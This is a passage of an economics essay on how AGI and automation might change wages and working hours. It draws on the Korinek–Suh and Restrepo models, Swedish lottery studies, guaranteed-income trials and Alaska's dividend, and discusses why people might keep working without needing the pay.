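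Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. Otherwise a group of workers could do better by setting up a zone without AI and producing what they used to produce. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, because Restrepo's economy before AGI has no computing power and people's skills are its only scarce resource. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, pay after the collapse equals pay in an economy without machines. Today's workers earn more than that because they work with a lot of equipment, and a zone without AI would need its share of equipment and land. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails for wages if other resources are scarce. Wages and the returns on those resources together would still rise, but workers who own none of the resources could be worse off.

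His result also concerns the total, so particular skills can still lose value. How abruptly they do depends on what limits AI. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only when doing so is profitable, and wages change smoothly. If AI lacks the right algorithm, an occupation's pay can drop suddenly when someone finds it.

### From pay to hours

Korinek and Suh's model and Restrepo's model both fix the amount of labour, so they don't show how working hours would change. The last column of the table adds the historical response of hours to pay (0.2% fewer hours for each 1% more pay) for a person who lives on her wages, starts at 40 hours a week and can choose her hours.

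| Scenario | Hourly pay | Her week |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, slow automation | Grows about 2% a year | 37 hours after 20 years |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI in 20 or 5 years | Falls to about 36% of its first level | 49 hours |
| Korinek and Suh, burst of automation | Falls as far, recovers from about year 9 | 49 hours, then shorter again |
| Restrepo, AGI | On average no lower than before AGI, then flat | 40 hours or slightly less |

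If pay grew by 18% a year, the fastest rate in Korinek and Suh's model, the working week would fall to fifteen hours in about 30 years under the same rule. So people who live on their wages would gain more from fairly fast automation that is never quite complete than from either extreme.

The 49-hour week is probably the least realistic entry. A woman who used to earn £20 an hour would now earn about £7.10, so she would make about £350 in a 49-hour week and would need to work 112 hours to keep her old weekly income of £800. A wage of £7.10 an hour is below the legal minimum in many rich countries, and an employer would also have to recruit, equip and manage her when a machine could do the same work for the same money. More likely, some people would work very long weeks at whatever jobs they could find, and many would find none. Average hours could then rise among people with jobs but fall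 across the whole population.

Now suppose the same woman owns a share of the machines. Her dividends grow by 18% a year while her hourly pay stays the same, so there is an income effect but no substitution effect. Say the first hour of work in a week bothers her as much as losing 0.5% of that week's spending. At £20 an hour, she stops working once she can spend £4,000 a week. Starting from £500 a week, she gets there in about twelve years. With the same technology, she works either far more than now or not at all, depending on what she owns.

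At least one model does let working time vary. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), parents divide their time between a job and raising children, with no leisure. Better AI makes them richer, and they have slightly more children and work slightly less. If AI replaces labour easily enough, pay falls, and parents instead have fewer children and work more. Yango considers that case implausible on present estimates, but it is the case the AGI models examine.

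### What people do with money they didn't earn

Lottery prizes isolate the income effect. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues matched about 200,000 players in three Swedish lotteries to official earnings records. They compared players who had the same chance of winning, such as those holding the same number of tickets in the same draw, so only luck decided who won more.

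Winning one million kronor (about $140,000) in a Swedish lottery shortened the winner's working week by 1.3 hours, or 4%, with a margin of error from 0.8 to 1.8 hours. That is a small response to a prize worth about six years of a typical Swede's disposable income. The share of winners with a job fell by two percentage points. Earnings dropped almost at once and were still lower ten years later. Winners didn't change employer or occupation more often than other people, and their spouses cut back less than they did. Cesarini and colleagues also cite a survey of Massachusetts lottery players whose earnings fell by about 11% of their extra income, which is close to the Swedish response and far below the 50% found in other American research.

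*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest American study of regular payments. For three years, 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes received $1,000 a month with no conditions, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The people who received $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their labour force participation was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their income from other sources was about $1,800 a year lower, or 16 cents for every extra dollar they received.

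The first version of the study, an *NBER Working Paper*, put the fall in participation at only 2.0 points, so the estimate depends somewhat on the method. It also reported that partners cut their hours by a similar amount and that the largest increase was in leisure time. According to *Key Findings* by OpenResearch, which ran the trial, single parents worked 2.8 hours a week less than single parents in the comparison group, presumably because they needed the time most. The effect on everyone else was too small to distinguish from zero.

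Smaller trials have had different results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, 30 of them randomised trials with published results on jobs. In those 30, the payments raised the share of people with work by 0.8 percentage points on average. Only four of the 30 paid at least 500 people, so the average rests mostly on small, noisy studies, and I would put more weight on the large trial.

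None of these payments went to everybody, but since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They think the share with jobs didn't fall because people spent the dividend locally, which created jobs and made up for those who worked less.

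### From small payments to an AI dividend

Taken literally, these results mean that ending the forty-hour week would take a very large unearned income. Spread over 30 years at 2% interest, the Swedish prize is worth about $6,250 a year. If hours kept falling in proportion to unearned income, a worker would need $120,000 a year of it to go from 40 hours to 15. The same calculation using the American trial gives between $140,000 and $285,000.

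There are good reasons to think such sums overstate how much money it would take for people to work less. Someone whose payments stop after three years would be unwise to give up a career. Lottery winners and trial participants also had their free time while most of their friends were at work, which made it less valuable. If everyone had the money, employers might offer jobs with shorter hours, which they would not do for a few scattered recipients.

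Another difference points the opposite way, towards shorter hours. If many people cut their hours at once, employers would have to raise pay to keep them, and higher pay would lead some of them to work more again. This effect exists in Alaska but would be weak in an economy where machines could do the work instead. The trial's participants were also poor, and poor people may value extra time with their children, relative to extra money, more or less than other people do.

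The bigger limitation of these studies is that every recipient could still earn about as much per hour as before, and none had a skill that had just lost its value. The studies are decent evidence that unearned income shortens the working week, but it is hard to infer from them any particular number of hours in an economy that AI runs.

### Working without needing the pay

Some people would keep working even with a large income. Most lottery winners did, though their average age was 48, and a prize of one million kronor isn't enough to retire on at that age.

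Status is one possible reason people would keep working. The best paid and people in unequal countries work long hours, but this is weak evidence that they do so for status, because they also have the most money to gain from extra work. If most income came from owning AI, an hour's wages would hardly change anyone's income rank. Ambitious people would probably compete for things like public office, prizes or an audience instead, which can take as much time as a job.

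The best evidence on whether work gives people a sense of purpose comes from an experiment with 745 refugees in camps in Bangladesh. Reshmaan Hussam and co-authors gave some of them paid work and others the same amount in cash. Work improved their mental wellbeing much more than cash alone did, and 66% of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay. But people in refugee camps have few other ways to fill their days. British pensioners, who have more, report greater life satisfaction than people of working age. The American trial gave people both money and free time, but Vivalt and colleagues found that their wellbeing was higher only in the first year. A job seems to matter most to people who have nothing else to structure their days, and a club, a choir or a course might also provide that structure.

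Restrepo is more pessimistic. He thinks work has made people feel that others would miss them if they stopped working, and that AGI would end this because living standards would no longer depend on human effort. The argument is persuasive when applied to accountants, but much less so for parents, friends or football coaches, whom people would miss for reasons unrelated to output.

Only one of these reasons, buyers' preference for a human, creates demand for paid work. People still pay to watch chess champions decades after computers began to beat them. Korinek and Suh call work that society keeps for people "nostalgic jobs", and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They show that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when full automation is possible. But they add that the jobs may not last, because human judges would be hard to defend if machines were demonstrably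 fairer, and customers may one day be unable to tell a robot from a person.

Restrepo objects that enough computing can make up for the missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that has perfect knowledge of its patient and never tires, and doubts that the patient would insist on a human. If he is right, the cost of that AI caps the human therapist's pay. But if buyers care that the therapist is human, no amount of computing produces the same service, and there is no cap. If people always spent a tenth of their income on such services, workers would always receive a tenth of all income. If output grew tenfold, that tenth would equal the economy's entire income today.

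Even if people still paid for individual human attention, working hours would be limited, because each hour of attention takes an hour of someone else's time. If adults bought an average of five hours of it a week, they would have to work an average of five hours a week to supply it. Work that serves many people at once, such as singing to a thousand listeners, takes far less time per customer. Long working weeks could return if a few rich owners bought most of the attention and everyone else supplied it.

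Most of what people would do for status, company or purpose wouldn't count as paid work. Official statistics would count a retired engineer's bicycle repairs for her neighbours as leisure if she did them for free and as a job if she charged £5 a bicycle, though her week would be the same. Whether she has gained free time depends mainly on whether she could stop without losing anything she needs.
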